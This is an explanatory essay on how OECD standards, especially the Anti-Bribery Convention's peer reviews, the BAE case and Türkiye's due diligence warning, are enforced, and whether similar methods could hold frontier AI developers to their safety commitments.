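# How OECD Standards Came to Be Enforced, and Whether the Same Methods Suit Frontier AI Safety Commitments

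## What kinds of commitments does the OECD produce, and what counts as enforcing them?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, most of them rich democracies. Twenty governments, including the United States, Canada and most of western Europe, signed its founding treaty in December 1960. It replaced the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, through which European states had worked together on recovery after the Second World War. Japan, Korea, Mexico, Chile and Costa Rica are among the countries that later joined. The treaty aims to promote economic growth, employment, financial stability and world trade. Much of the OECD's output is statistics and policy advice, but its members also use it to write standards for one another on subjects including chemical testing, tax secrecy, bribery and artificial intelligence.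 The OECD cannot fine a government or a company for ignoring these standards, but some of them have changed national laws, prosecutions and company conduct. How they did so depends on what kind of promise each standard contains and what happens to a party that breaks it.

A Council, with one representative from each member country and one from the European Union, makes the OECD's formal decisions. More than 300 committees and other expert bodies develop the standards and review what governments do about them. A Secretariat of more than 3,500 people supports both, according to the OECD's *Organisational structure* page. The OECD's founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), bars these staff from taking instructions from any government. This matters for reviews because an official who helps draft a critical report on a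 country does not answer to that country.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), whose contents are usually called the OECD AI Principles, followed a typical route. In May 2018 the committee for digital policy agreed to form an expert group. More than 50 people from government, industry, universities, trade unions and civil society took part, and the group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's text into a draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft in March. The Council adopted it at a meeting of ministers on 22 May 2019.

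The OECD Council acts by mutual agreement. Each member has one vote, and one objection is normally enough to stop a proposal. A member that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain, and the measure then applies only to the other members. Even a legally binding measure applies to a member only after that member has completed its own constitutional procedures, and any member can leave the organisation on twelve months' notice. The treaty provides for no court, fines or expulsion procedure. Every OECD duty is therefore one that the government in question accepted, and the difficulty comes later, when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

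### The kinds of instrument

The OECD's legal directorate sorts OECD instruments into five categories. Two of them, Decisions and Recommendations, are acts of the Council. A Decision legally binds every member that did not abstain. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but it carries a political commitment, and the OECD expects adherents to do their best to implement it. (An adherent is any government that has accepted an instrument, whether or not it belongs to the OECD.) Declarations are made by the governments that endorse them, not by the Council. The directorate now classes them as "Substantive Outcome Documents", which it says usually set general principles or long-term goals. International agreements are treaties negotiated within the OECD, and they bind the states that become parties, including non-members. The last category holds the remaining arrangements and understandings,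 such as the one on government support for export credits.

These labels determine whether a government that ignores an instrument has broken the law, but not whether anyone would notice or respond. Instruments with different labels can also be used together. For instance, four binding Decisions support the general principles in the 1976 Declaration on international investment by obliging governments to carry out particular procedures.

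### Binding on states, voluntary for companies

Of the two best-known OECD regimes on company conduct, one is a treaty with no sanctions behind it, and the other is a set of voluntary guidelines with some means of enforcement.

The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997), or Anti-Bribery Convention, is a binding treaty. Each of its 46 parties must make it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win or keep business, and must make companies liable as well as individuals. Penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Article 5 forbids parties from letting national economic interest or relations with another state influence an investigation or prosecution. National authorities impose the penalties on the people and firms that pay bribes. The Convention provides no penalty for a government that neglects its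 duties, for example by passing the law but never opening a case.

Under Article 12 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, the parties agree to a programme of "systematic follow-up". The Working Group on Bribery, a committee of all the parties, reviews each country in turn. The measures listed on the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page for a country that falls short are a press release and a technical or high-level mission to its capital. The Convention does not let the group fine a government or take it to court. The OECD Council suspended Russia's participation in the group in April 2022, but it did so because of the war against Ukraine, not bribery, and it kept Russia under review.

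The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are an annex to the OECD's *Declaration on International Investment and Multinational Enterprises* (1976), in which governments jointly recommend standards of conduct to companies on matters such as human rights, labour, the environment and disclosure. For companies, observance is "voluntary and not legally enforceable". Under the OECD's *Decision of the Council on the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2000, revised 2023), however, every adherent government "shall" set up a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints about companies. The government must also staff and fund the office and submit it to periodic peer review by officials of other governments. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), an annual report on the system, counts such offices in 52 countries.

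OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, describes this split in its *OECD Guidelines* and adds that governments must ensure that the Guidelines "are implemented and observed". That overstates the duty, because governments have to run an NCP and further the effectiveness of the Guidelines, but the Decision does not oblige them to make any company comply. An NCP may choose to publish a finding on whether a company observed the Guidelines, which practitioners call a determination, if national law and its own procedures allow. The OECD itself cannot make such a finding, because its Investment Committee, which oversees the system, "shall not reach conclusions on the conduct of individual enterprises".

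The binding part is not automatically enforced either. The Decision requires governments to fund NCPs but lets them take account of their "internal budget capacity and practices", and the OECD's annual report found some offices still short of resources in 2025. Three of the 52 had not yet adopted any procedure for handling cases, a quarter of a century after governments gave NCPs that task. Governments face no penalty for this, and neither does a party to the Anti-Bribery Convention that never prosecutes. In both regimes the legal duty falls on the state and affects companies only when the state acts, by prosecuting under the Convention or by publishing a statement under the Decision.

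### Where the AI Principles stand

No treaty or complaint office backs the AI Principles. The Council "recommends" that adherent governments promote and implement five principles for trustworthy AI and five national policies. It also "calls on" AI actors, meaning anyone who plays an active part in developing, deploying or operating an AI system, to apply the principles. Since a revision in May 2024, the robustness principle has included a provision that mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, so that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. If a developer built no such mechanism, neither the developer nor the government of the country where it is based would break a binding OECD rule.

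The OECD follows up on its AI Principles less closely than on the Anti-Bribery Convention. The Working Group on Bribery meets four times a year and adopts reports on single countries. The digital policy committee must give the Council one general report on the AI Principles within five years of the latest revision, and then at least one every ten years. An earlier report, by the OECD (2024), responded to the Council's 2019 request and helped prepare that revision. It relied mainly on a survey in which officials report their own country's AI policies twice a year, supplemented by a questionnaire to adherents. By January 2024 the resulting database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Forty-one of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The report concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation.

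That conclusion deserves some caution, because the survey records what governments say they have launched, and a national strategy may not change what any developer does. Governments outside the group of adherents were also writing AI policies in those years, so the totals cannot show how much the Principles contributed. Better evidence of influence is that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the OECD's definition of an "AI system". But lawmakers can adopt a definition without anyone checking whether the governments that agreed on it keep their other commitments. The AI Principles are among the OECD's weaker means of holding a particular government or company to its word.

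### Four questions about enforcement

Since legal form predicts so little, a better measure is needed. Enforcement power, in the sense that matters for comparing these regimes, is the capacity to find out what a party did, to judge it without its consent, and to make an adverse judgement costly. Four questions bring it out:

1. Who gathers the facts, and can the reviewed party withhold them?
2. Can the reviewed party block the judgement?
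3. What does an adverse judgement cost, and who imposes that cost?
4. Did conduct change?

OECD members have an unusual advantage in establishing facts, because they agreed in the founding treaty to give the organisation the information it needs for its work. But governments still choose what to report in a questionnaire, which is the weakness of the survey on AI policy. The Working Group on Bribery sends reviewers to the country and hears from companies, academics and civil society as well as ministries, which makes it harder for a government to hide that it is not enforcing a law. A National Contact Point (NCP) is less able to establish facts, because its main tool is mediation, which needs both sides to agree. The Decision lists what the NCP should publish if a company will not take part.

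The OECD normally decides by consensus, which would let every government veto the report on itself. The Working Group avoids this with a rule called consensus minus one, under which the reviewed country cannot block the findings or recommendations. Other decisions, such as admitting a new party, still require everyone's agreement. A company facing an NCP has no vote, but the NCP may still not make a determination, either because it chooses not to or because national rules forbid it.

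An OECD press release about a country's poor record hurts the country only when someone outside the OECD acts on it, perhaps a prosecutor abroad, an investor, a ministry that awards contracts, or voters. An OECD judgement can therefore lose most of its force over ten years while remaining just as well founded, because the people who used to act on it have stopped. Anyone who credits a result to an OECD standard also has to ask whether those people would have acted without it.

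Conduct is the hardest thing to establish. New laws are easy to count, but a country can make foreign bribery an offence and never use the law. Bribes are secret, so nobody has a direct count of them. Even a regime that restrains its own companies may only shift the business to rivals from countries outside it, which is known as leakage. The companies under review then behave better, while the amount of bribery in the world stays roughly the same.

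These questions matter for frontier AI because it lacks the usual separation between those who make promises and those who check them. Under the Anti-Bribery Convention, governments made the promises, other governments check them, and some of the evidence lies in court files and newspapers that no ministry controls. Frontier AI developers, the firms that build the most capable models, have publicly promised to assess and limit severe risks, chiefly at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each developer wrote its own promise, or at least chose to sign it, and holds the models, test results and internal records that would show whether it kept its word. Few outsiders can examine any of these. Who gathers the facts therefore matters more for AI than it did for bribery, where a foreign prosecutor or a reporter could sometimes supply what a government left out. The Guidelines are the closer precedent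 in one respect, because under them an official body judges a company by a standard the company never had to accept.

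## How does review under the Anti-Bribery Convention work?

The review system grew out of a complaint about unfair competition. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials, but its main competitors did not. American firms complained that they were losing contracts to rivals who could still pay bribes, and the US government eventually sought to have the same rule applied to those rivals. Any country that agreed to a ban had reason to fear that others would sign and then not enforce it, so the governments agreed to monitor one another even before they agreed on a treaty.

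### From an American law to a treaty

In the mid-1970s, the Watergate prosecutors found questionable company donations to President Nixon's re-election campaign, and reporters found that US firms were also paying officials abroad. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, offered an amnesty to companies that disclosed past payments and set up internal controls. More than 400 companies admitted to substantial bribes, according to *The OECD Convention on Bribery* (Pieth, Low and Bonucci, 2014), a legal commentary on the treaty. One of the most embarrassing cases involved Lockheed, a large defence contractor, and Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka. President Ford's administration proposed requiring companies to disclose bribes. President Carter's went further, and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of December 1977 made the bribes themselves a crime.

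The United Nations tried to negotiate a matching treaty and gave up in 1979. Over the next decade American business pressed the government to weaken the FCPA or make foreign competitors follow similar rules. The Commerce Department published estimates of the contracts US firms had lost to bribery by foreign rivals, counting 100 cases worth $45 billion up to 1994 and 239 cases worth $108 billion between 1994 and 1998. These figures came partly from the firms' own complaints and from intelligence reports, so they are better evidence of what drove American policy than of how much bribery there was.

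In 1988 Congress narrowed the cases in which a company was liable for payments by its agents, and told the president to seek an international agreement on foreign bribery. The United States took the issue to the OECD in 1989 because it distrusted the UN and because the OECD's members were the main exporting countries. Progress was slow. Every OECD country outlawed bribery of its own officials, but most governments felt no responsibility for what their companies paid to officials abroad. The vast majority even let companies deduct such bribes from their taxable income.

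The Clinton administration pushed much harder from 1993, and on 27 May 1994 the OECD Council adopted a Recommendation. It asked members to take effective measures against foreign bribery and listed areas of law for them to examine. It was not binding, but in it members agreed to review regularly what each of them had done. On 11 April 1996 the Council recommended that members still allowing tax deductions for foreign bribes re-examine the practice "with the intention of denying this deductibility". The Council also told its tax committee to monitor the result, according to *OECD Council Agrees to Recommend Ending Tax Deductibility of Bribes* (1996) by Transparency International, an anti-corruption campaign group that welcomed the move.

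By 1997 several governments, led by France and Germany, wanted the criminal rules in a binding treaty. In May the members compromised, agreeing to put criminal legislation before their parliaments by 1 April 1998 and, in the meantime, to negotiate a treaty and open it for signature by the end of 1997. They finished the text on 21 November, and ministers signed it on 17 December. Pieth and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A country acting alone would only lose contracts to its rivals, but it would lose little if they acted too.

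### What the Convention requires

The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* has 17 articles, and four of them matter most for review.

Article 1 defines the offence as offering, promising or giving an undue advantage to a foreign official, directly or through a go-between, to win or keep business or gain some other improper advantage. It applies to the person who pays, not the official who takes the money, and it leaves out bribes between private companies. The official commentaries also exclude small "facilitation payments", made to get an official to do a routine job such as issuing a permit.

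Under Article 5, national economic interest, relations with other states, and the identity of the people or companies involved must not influence a case. The article does not mention national security, and the British government later relied on that omission.

Under Article 12, the monitoring clause, a government that joins agrees both to undergo review and to supply reviewers for other countries.

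Under Article 15, the Convention would enter into force on the sixtieth day after five of the ten largest exporters had ratified it, provided those five accounted for at least 60 per cent of the ten's combined exports. No major exporter would therefore have to give up bribery before enough of its competitors did. Japan, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada ratified between October and 17 December 1998, and the Convention entered into force on 15 February 1999. The UK counted towards the threshold although its implementing legislation did not take effect until February 2002.

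Parties to the Convention may use their own legal concepts instead of copying the treaty's wording into their laws, as long as the overall result meets the standard. The negotiators called this "functional equivalence". Germany and Japan, for example, can treat company liability differently if the sanctions in both are effective. Reviewers therefore have to judge how a whole legal system works rather than simply compare texts, and governments often contest their judgments.

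### How a review runs

A review starts when the Secretariat sends the country two questionnaires, a standard one and one about its particular problems. After consulting the country, the Working Group picks two other parties as lead examiners, and those two governments choose the experts, who are typically prosecutors, police officers and justice ministry lawyers. In the current round the OECD (2024) also publishes a call for written submissions, so that campaigners, companies and academics can send evidence the government may have left out.

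The examiners and Secretariat staff then visit the country and question ministries, police, prosecutors, judges and tax officials. They also meet companies, lawyers and civil society groups. The country does not have to disclose information protected by its own laws, which can include details of a live investigation.

After the visit, the examiners and the Secretariat write a draft report with recommendations, and the country comments on it. The draft then goes to a plenary meeting of the Working Group in Paris. At the first reading, the examiners present their case, the country replies and any other party can ask questions. According to Pieth and colleagues, the country sees the draft recommendations that evening and argues about them at a second reading the next day. The group added a third reading after disputes over what it had agreed. It now settles the report, the summary and the press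 release before delegates go home.

The group adopts the report by consensus minus one, a rule that is not in the Convention. The group's chair proposed it during the first round of reviews, and the parties accepted it. The reviewed country can have its objections printed in the report, and the group can then state publicly that it disagrees with them.

The rule removes only the reviewed country's veto. If a second party sides with that country, there is no consensus and the group has to change the text. Two countries with the same gap in their laws could in principle protect each other. Pieth and colleagues think this unlikely, because the chair and the Secretariat look for inconsistencies between reports, and because the parties compete for the same contracts and so have little reason to go easy on one another. Mark Pieth chaired the Working Group for many years, so he knows the process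 well but is not a neutral judge of it.

The OECD publishes every report on its website. Within 24 months, the reviewed country must report in writing on what it has done about each recommendation, and the OECD group publishes its assessment. In June 2026, the group adopted such a follow-up report on Luxembourg. Two weeks later, it released full reports on Latvia, which it commended for progress, and Slovakia, where it found significant shortcomings, according to *OECD group's foreign bribery reports on Latvia, Slovakia highlight work to do* (Boguslawski, 2026).

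Countries also face questions between reviews. At each of the group's meetings, a quarter of the parties report on their foreign bribery cases, and other delegates can raise allegations they have read about or come across in their own investigations. The Secretariat keeps a running list of cases, which delegates call the Matrix. The discussions are confidential, which helps prosecutors speak openly, but it also means outsiders cannot tell how hard the questioning is.

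### What the four phases test

Each country goes through the process repeatedly, and the standard rises from having a law to using it.

| Phase | What examiners test | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the country's laws, as written, meet the Convention | None |
| 2 | Whether the authorities have the structures to apply those laws, and do apply them | About a week |
| 3 (adopted in 2009) | Progress on Phase 2 weaknesses, changes in the law, enforcement results | About three days |
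| 4 (launched in 2016) | Enforcement, unfinished Phase 3 recommendations, problems particular to the country | Two to four days |

Phase 1 dealt only with legal texts, yet Pieth and colleagues report that the group found major deficiencies needing immediate legislation in about a third of the countries it examined.

If a country does badly, the group can make it repeat a phase. The Latin suffix "bis" marks a second evaluation and "ter" a third. Phase 1bis was fairly neutral, and in it the group looked again at laws that a country had amended in response to criticism. From Phase 2 onwards, a repeat evaluation has signalled dissatisfaction. Japan, Luxembourg and the UK all underwent Phase 2bis. A repeat means another questionnaire, visit and public report, and it takes up the time of officials in several ministries, some of whom may have had little interest in the Convention before.

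### What the group can do about persistent failure

When a country still fails to act, the Working Group can take further measures. The OECD guide lists them without fixing an order, and the group can add others. Arranged roughly by how much pressure they apply, they are:

1. Expedited reporting, in which the country reports to every meeting instead of after two years.
2. A sub-group of members that meets the country's officials face to face and advises on next steps.
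3. An action plan, which the country drafts and the group can send back as inadequate.
4. A letter from the chair to the responsible ministers, or an invitation to the country's ambassador to come and discuss the group's concerns.
5. A technical mission, in which experts travel to the country to discuss possible solutions.
6. A high-level mission, in which the chair, the head of the OECD's Anti-Corruption Division and several heads of national delegations meet ministers.
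7. A formal public statement of concern.
8. An online list of high-priority recommendations that the country has not carried out.
9. Public suspension of the country's progress to the next phase.
10. A due diligence warning, which is a public statement that the country's failings may justify closer checks on its companies.

The due diligence warning is the only one of these measures aimed at a country's firms as well as its officials. A bank or foreign customer that reads it may ask a company from that country for more documents, take longer to decide or go elsewhere. Before issuing it, the group must warn the country in confidence at a plenary meeting.

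The group has used most of the milder measures. Pieth and colleagues record official letters to the governments of the Czech Republic, Finland, Japan and Slovakia, requests for six-month reports from countries including Canada and Italy, and a high-level mission to the UK. Other missions have gone to Argentina, Brazil, Japan, Russia and Sweden. Due diligence warnings are much rarer. The most recent, against Türkiye, shows how long a country can resist the group's pressure before the group issues one.

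Türkiye ratified the Convention in 2000. In 2019 the Working Group threatened to send a high-level mission to Ankara the following year unless the government took concrete action by October, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Turkey's foreign bribery enforcement framework needs to be urgently strengthened* (2019). It complained, among other things, that Turkish courts could punish a company only if an individual had first been charged or convicted. The Phase 4 report of June 2024 credited the government with some improvements, such as compulsory training for staff of the export credit agency and the foreign ministry, but the OECD's *Türkiye's foreign bribery enforcement remains poor and needs urgent overhaul* (2024) gives the overall verdict in its title. The group made 71 recommendations. Two years later Türkiye had fully carried out 10, partly carried out 12 and not carried out 49, according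 to the follow-up figures in Middle East Forum's *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development Slams Turkey's Lack of Foreign Bribery*, an article by a US think tank that is critical of the Turkish government.

The group issued its warning about Türkiye on 9 July 2026. It cited the defect in company liability that it had criticised in 2019, weak protection for whistleblowers, and "no meaningful efforts" to investigate and prosecute allegations. The OECD (2026) called the warning an exceptional step and said that trading partners, development banks and other governments might need to look more closely at Turkish companies. It said the warning would stand until the group decided Türkiye had dealt with the problems. Boguslawski (2026), in *Turkey gets rare OECD due-diligence warning over long-term anti-bribery failings*, counted almost two decades of criticism before the warning.

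Nobody has to act on the warning. A German bank that goes on treating a Turkish builder as before breaks no rule, and the guide does not tell lenders what closer checks should involve. In her slides for a talk, *The Fight Against Foreign Bribery*, Julia Fromholz, who heads the OECD's Anti-Corruption Division, named slow progress on recommendations as one of the Working Group's challenges for 2025 and beyond.

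### The BAE case

The group had threatened the same measure 18 years earlier against Britain, a far more powerful member. British law on foreign bribery in the early 2000s consisted of Acts of 1889 and 1906 and an old common-law offence. In its first review, in December 1999, the Working Group expressed serious concerns and urged new legislation. The government insisted that existing law was enough, then amended it in 2001 to state that it covered officials abroad. The group asked for a comprehensive new statute in 2002 and again in 2005. Ministers published a draft bill in 2003, promised to revise it after a parliamentary committee criticised it, and abandoned it in December 2005.

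The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes complex fraud in the UK, was then investigating BAE Systems, the country's largest arms manufacturer, over the Al Yamamah contracts to supply arms to Saudi Arabia. In December 2005 the Attorney General, the minister who supervised the SFO, wrote to other ministers to ask whether the investigation was in the public interest, quoting Article 5 in full. They replied that Article 5 might not apply to an "early view" of whether a case was viable, and warned that Saudi Arabia might cancel its planned purchase of Typhoon fighter aircraft.

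In September 2006, Saudi officials then threatened to end co-operation with Britain on security and intelligence. The courts later assumed that they had made this threat, because campaigners alleged it and the government did not deny it. On 8 December the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to the Attorney General. He acknowledged that Article 5 ruled out economic considerations and argued from national security, but he also mentioned "the critical difficulty presented to the negotiations over the Typhoon contract". The SFO's director met the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia three times, and the ambassador told him that lives in Britain were at risk. The director dropped the investigation on 14 December 2006.

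The Working Group issued a public statement of serious concern in January 2007. In March the OECD (2007) announced a further examination of the UK, which became the Phase 2bis review. Canada and France supplied the lead examiners, who sent 125 questions and spent three days in London in April 2008.

The UK government left many of the examiners' questions unanswered, including many about Al Yamamah. Its memorandum did not follow the numbering of the questions, so the examiners struggled to see which ones it had skipped. The export credit agency, which had insured BAE's Saudi contracts, would not say whether it had done anything about the alleged bribery, citing its duty of confidence to its client.

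Much of the examiners' evidence that commercial arguments had reached the Attorney General came from a lawsuit. Two British campaign groups, the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) and The Corner House, had asked the courts to review the SFO's decision, and the government had to disclose internal documents to them. These included the exchange of letters about Article 5, which became public in February 2008. The government had not mentioned the letters when the Working Group questioned it a year earlier. The OECD's report of the review, *United Kingdom* (2008), relies heavily on the disclosed documents.

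The campaigners won in the High Court on 10 April 2008 and lost on appeal in the House of Lords on 30 July, as CAAT's *International watchdog criticises cancellation of BAE investigation* (2008) records. The High Court found no evidence that anyone in government had seriously considered an alternative to dropping the case. The Lords held that whether anyone had done so was not the legal question, because the director had wide discretion and was entitled to decide that protecting British lives outweighed the public interest in the prosecution.

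The UK argued that Article 5 does not exclude national security considerations because it does not mention them. The Working Group's examiners declined to settle the point in a report on one country, and assumed for the sake of argument that the UK was right. They concluded that when national security and the considerations Article 5 bars both favour dropping a case, the prosecutor must examine the security argument especially strictly, because it could easily serve as cover for a commercial one.

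They found that this had not happened. The SFO had never consulted the security services directly and had relied on the ambassador, who had apparently taken part in the Typhoon negotiations. The public statements about the threats established that they were real and would have serious consequences if Saudi Arabia carried them out, but revealed little about how likely that was. There was also no sign that British officials had protested to the Saudi government or consulted allies about the threats.

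The UK also argued that the Convention did not cover what ministers wrote or said, because the director alone made the decision. The OECD examiners rejected this argument. In their view, Article 5 also requires the wider government to look for alternatives and to keep economic arguments away from prosecutors. In June 2007, Blair had told reporters that continuing the investigation would have cost Britain thousands of jobs. The examiners concluded that what they had learned had "reinforced and intensified" the group's concerns about whether the decision was consistent with the Convention, but they did not declare a breach.

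The Working Group adopted the report on 16 October 2008. It said it was "disappointed and seriously concerned" and noted that the UK had not successfully prosecuted any company for foreign bribery in the ten years since ratification (OECD, 2008). The group asked for a new bribery law and effective company liability as high priorities. It also called for an end to the rule that prosecutors needed the Attorney General's consent, and asked the UK to consider reopening the Al Yamamah case if circumstances changed. The UK had to report in writing on legislation at every meeting.

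The report also warned that if the UK failed to pass an effective law, commercial partners and development banks might need to carry out "increased due diligence over UK companies". Pieth and colleagues describe this as a threat to consider trade sanctions. The report's wording is much milder, and the Working Group had no power to restrict trade. But the difference might not have mattered much to a British exporter bidding for a project financed by the World Bank.

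Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, and it came into force in July 2011. It created a specific offence of bribing a foreign official. It also made a company liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors no longer had to show that a senior executive was involved, which had been the main obstacle to convicting large companies. Prosecutions now needed the consent of senior prosecutors rather than the Attorney General. Each of these changes addressed a recommendation in the 2008 report. Lawyers at the time considered the Act tough even compared with the FCPA.

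### How much was the review, and how much the scandal?

Reviews alone had achieved little in Britain. According to Transparency International's *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008), the government promised a new law in June 2000 and was still promising one "next year" eight years later. By then the OECD Working Group on Bribery had made the same request in three separate reviews and obtained one narrow amendment. Transparency International thought that other governments were "particularly incensed" by the BAE decision. It seems unlikely that the Working Group would have threatened British companies over a delayed bill without the scandal.

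The scandal alone also seems unlikely to have produced this particular law. The public argument was about whether a prime minister should be able to influence a criminal investigation and how to respond to a threat from an ally. Greater independence for prosecutors would have been an obvious remedy. A new offence for companies that fail to prevent bribery was less obvious, since a gap in company law was not what let BAE escape. The Working Group already had a list of defects from its earlier reviews, and it was able to use the anger over one case to press for fixing all of them.

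The timing suggests that the Working Group's deadlines mattered too. The government closed a consultation on bribery law in March 2006 but didn't publish the results until a year later, shortly before it had to report to the group in March 2007. At the same time, it sent the subject back to the Law Commission, the official body that proposes legal reforms. The number of open investigations rose to 17 at the SFO and seven at the City of London Police by August 2008. That month, the country also secured its first conviction for foreign bribery, of an executive who had paid £83,000 to two Ugandan officials.

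But Britain also had its own reformers. The Law Commission had called the law uncertain and inconsistent in 1998, before the OECD's first review, and parliamentary committees and campaign groups had pressed for change since. A new law might have come eventually without foreign pressure. Pieth and colleagues argue that the long delays prove the pressure was necessary. The delays do show that domestic reformers were not succeeding on their own, but they cannot show whether the reviewers or the press coverage finally led ministers to act.

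Türkiye offers a rough comparison. It received similar complaints about company liability for almost as long and was reviewed repeatedly, but no episode brought the government before its own courts and forced it to publish internal letters. The law still had the same defect in 2026. The two countries differ in many other ways, including press freedom and judicial independence, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits the view that review works best when someone inside the country can use the report.

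The SFO never reopened the Al Yamamah investigation. BAE's largest penalty, $400 million, came from the United States in 2010.

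## Did the Convention reduce bribery?

The Bribery Act of 2010 gave Britain a strong law, but that does not show that British companies stopped paying bribes. For the Convention to reduce bribery, parliaments had to pass laws, prosecutors had to use them, and companies had to stop paying. Researchers can count the laws and the cases, but they have had to estimate the effect on bribery indirectly.

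### Laws without cases

All 46 parties have outlawed foreign bribery, though reviewers still find gaps in many of the laws. By the end of 2024, 16 parties had never reported a criminal, civil or administrative sanction for it, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). The other 30 had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies in criminal proceedings since 1999, and had imposed another 201 civil and administrative sanctions.

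Belgium improved its bribery law but enforced it little. After its 2013 review, it gave prosecutors more time to bring bribery cases, widened company liability and protected whistleblowers. Yet by its next review it had convicted only five people and sanctioned no company, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery*.

Much of the recent growth in sanctions has come from cases against companies. The *OECD Working Group on Bribery 2021 Annual Report*, which the Dutch legal site Bijzonderstrafrecht.nl republished, counted 684 people and 245 companies that had received criminal sanctions by the end of 2020. Over the next four years each total grew by about 70. The rate for companies rose from about 11 a year to about 17, while the OECD estimates that new criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year before 2022 to about 22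 a year since. The OECD suggests that prosecutors are making wider use of settlements without trial, in which a company typically accepts a penalty and conditions and avoids a conviction.

Transparency International grades the main exporting countries by how many cases they open, charge and conclude, relative to their share of world exports. It rated seven countries as active enforcers in 2018 and four in 2020. *Exporting Corruption 2022* listed only Switzerland and the United States, which together accounted for 11.8 per cent of world exports. Britain had slipped from active to moderate enforcement, according to Compliance Chief 360's *Transparency International: foreign bribery enforcement at historic low*, little more than a decade after its new law came into force.

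These counts measure enforcement, so they are a poor guide to how much companies bribe. A country with no cases may have honest exporters or inactive prosecutors, and a rise in cases may mean more bribery or better detection. Ranking countries by prosecutions would make those that try hardest to enforce the law look the most corrupt.

### What the delegates felt

In 2015 a political scientist sent a survey to 192 people, almost everyone who had recently taken part in the Working Group on Bribery. Of the 74 who replied, eight were OECD staff and the rest were national delegates. The researcher also interviewed 17 participants between 2014 and 2020.

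About three-quarters of respondents thought the group put strong peer pressure on governments, choosing "to a large extent" or "completely" on the survey's scale. Only about half rated its ability to create public pressure that highly. Just under 70 per cent thought it was good at helping countries learn from one another. Nine in ten agreed that they personally felt pressure when their country had recommendations to carry out.

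Delegates especially dreaded having to repeat an evaluation because it creates work for other ministries. One delegate could think of nothing worse the group might do. Several said the threat alone had prompted their governments to act, though not always enough.

The pressure often went no further than the delegate's own ministry. About half of the delegates worked for justice ministries, prosecution services or attorneys general. Other governments questioned the delegates in Paris, but not the finance ministry or the accountants' association, which felt less bound by what the group had agreed. One delegate reported a bad evaluation to the government and hardly anyone reacted. Ministers set the budgets for investigators, and several delegates said that foreign bribery had dropped down their government's list of priorities. A scandal could change this quickly. German enforcement picked up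 after the bribery scandal at the engineering company Siemens. Delegates elsewhere described using the group's reports to win arguments with reluctant departments at home.

The survey is good evidence of how the reviews feel to the people who take part, but it cannot show that the reviews changed anything. The respondents were judging a process they run themselves, and more than 60 per cent of those invited did not reply. The survey left out ministers, who decide whether to enforce the law, and companies, which decide whether to pay bribes. A delegate may also feel intense pressure even though their government has already decided what to do.

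### How to ask a company whether it paid

The Convention makes it harder to measure bribery by asking companies about it, because it gives companies from member countries a new reason to hide their bribes. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) reports evidence of this from an annual survey of foreign companies in Vietnam, which asked directly whether firms in the respondent's line of business commonly made unofficial payments. In 2009, about 26 per cent of companies from countries in the Convention skipped the question. In 2010, after the Working Group had begun Phase 3, the round of reviews that concentrates on enforcement, 33 per cent skipped it. Companies from other countries showed no such increase. If the companies that stopped answering were the ones that paid bribes, answers to the direct question would have shown a fall in bribery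 that never happened.

Jensen and Malesky therefore relied on a list experiment, a technique that lets people report something illegal without admitting to it. The survey split companies at random into two groups. One group saw a list of three harmless things that a company might do to get its business licence faster:

- following the procedures on a website;
- hiring a local consultancy or law firm;
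- looking for a local partner that was already registered.

The other group saw the same list with a fourth item, paying an informal charge to speed things up. Each company said how many of these things it had done, but not which ones.

An answer of "two" does not reveal whether a company paid a bribe. But because the lists were assigned at random, the two groups should have done the harmless things equally often on average, so any difference between their average answers must come from the bribe. The average was 1.629 for the group with the short list and 1.882 for the group with the long list. The difference of 0.253 means that about 25 per cent of companies had paid a bribe when they registered. The same method with a different list showed that about 19 per cent of companies competing for government contracts had paid a kickback.

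### Comparing changes

Jensen and Malesky then tested whether Phase 3 had made a difference. Companies from member countries are richer and come from more democratic places than most, so simply comparing them with other companies would confuse the Convention's effect with the effects of these and other differences. The researchers instead used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed.

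Among companies from member countries, about 30 per cent of those that entered Vietnam before 2010 had paid a bribe to register, against 22 per cent of those that entered later, a fall of eight points. Among companies from non-member countries, the share rose by about six points, from 21 per cent to nearly 27 per cent. Vietnam had joined the World Trade Organization in 2007, and many observers thought that corruption was growing as foreign money came in. If companies from member countries would otherwise have followed the same upward path, Phase 3 reduced their rate of bribery by about 14 points, not just eight.

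Jensen and Malesky's preferred estimate, which adjusts for company size, ownership, industry and year of survey, is 19.3 points. The estimate ranges from 12 to 28 points depending on which adjustments they make. In the preferred estimate, bribery by member companies fell by only about five points, while bribery by non-member companies rose by 14.4 points. Most of the estimated effect is therefore a rise in bribery that member companies avoided.

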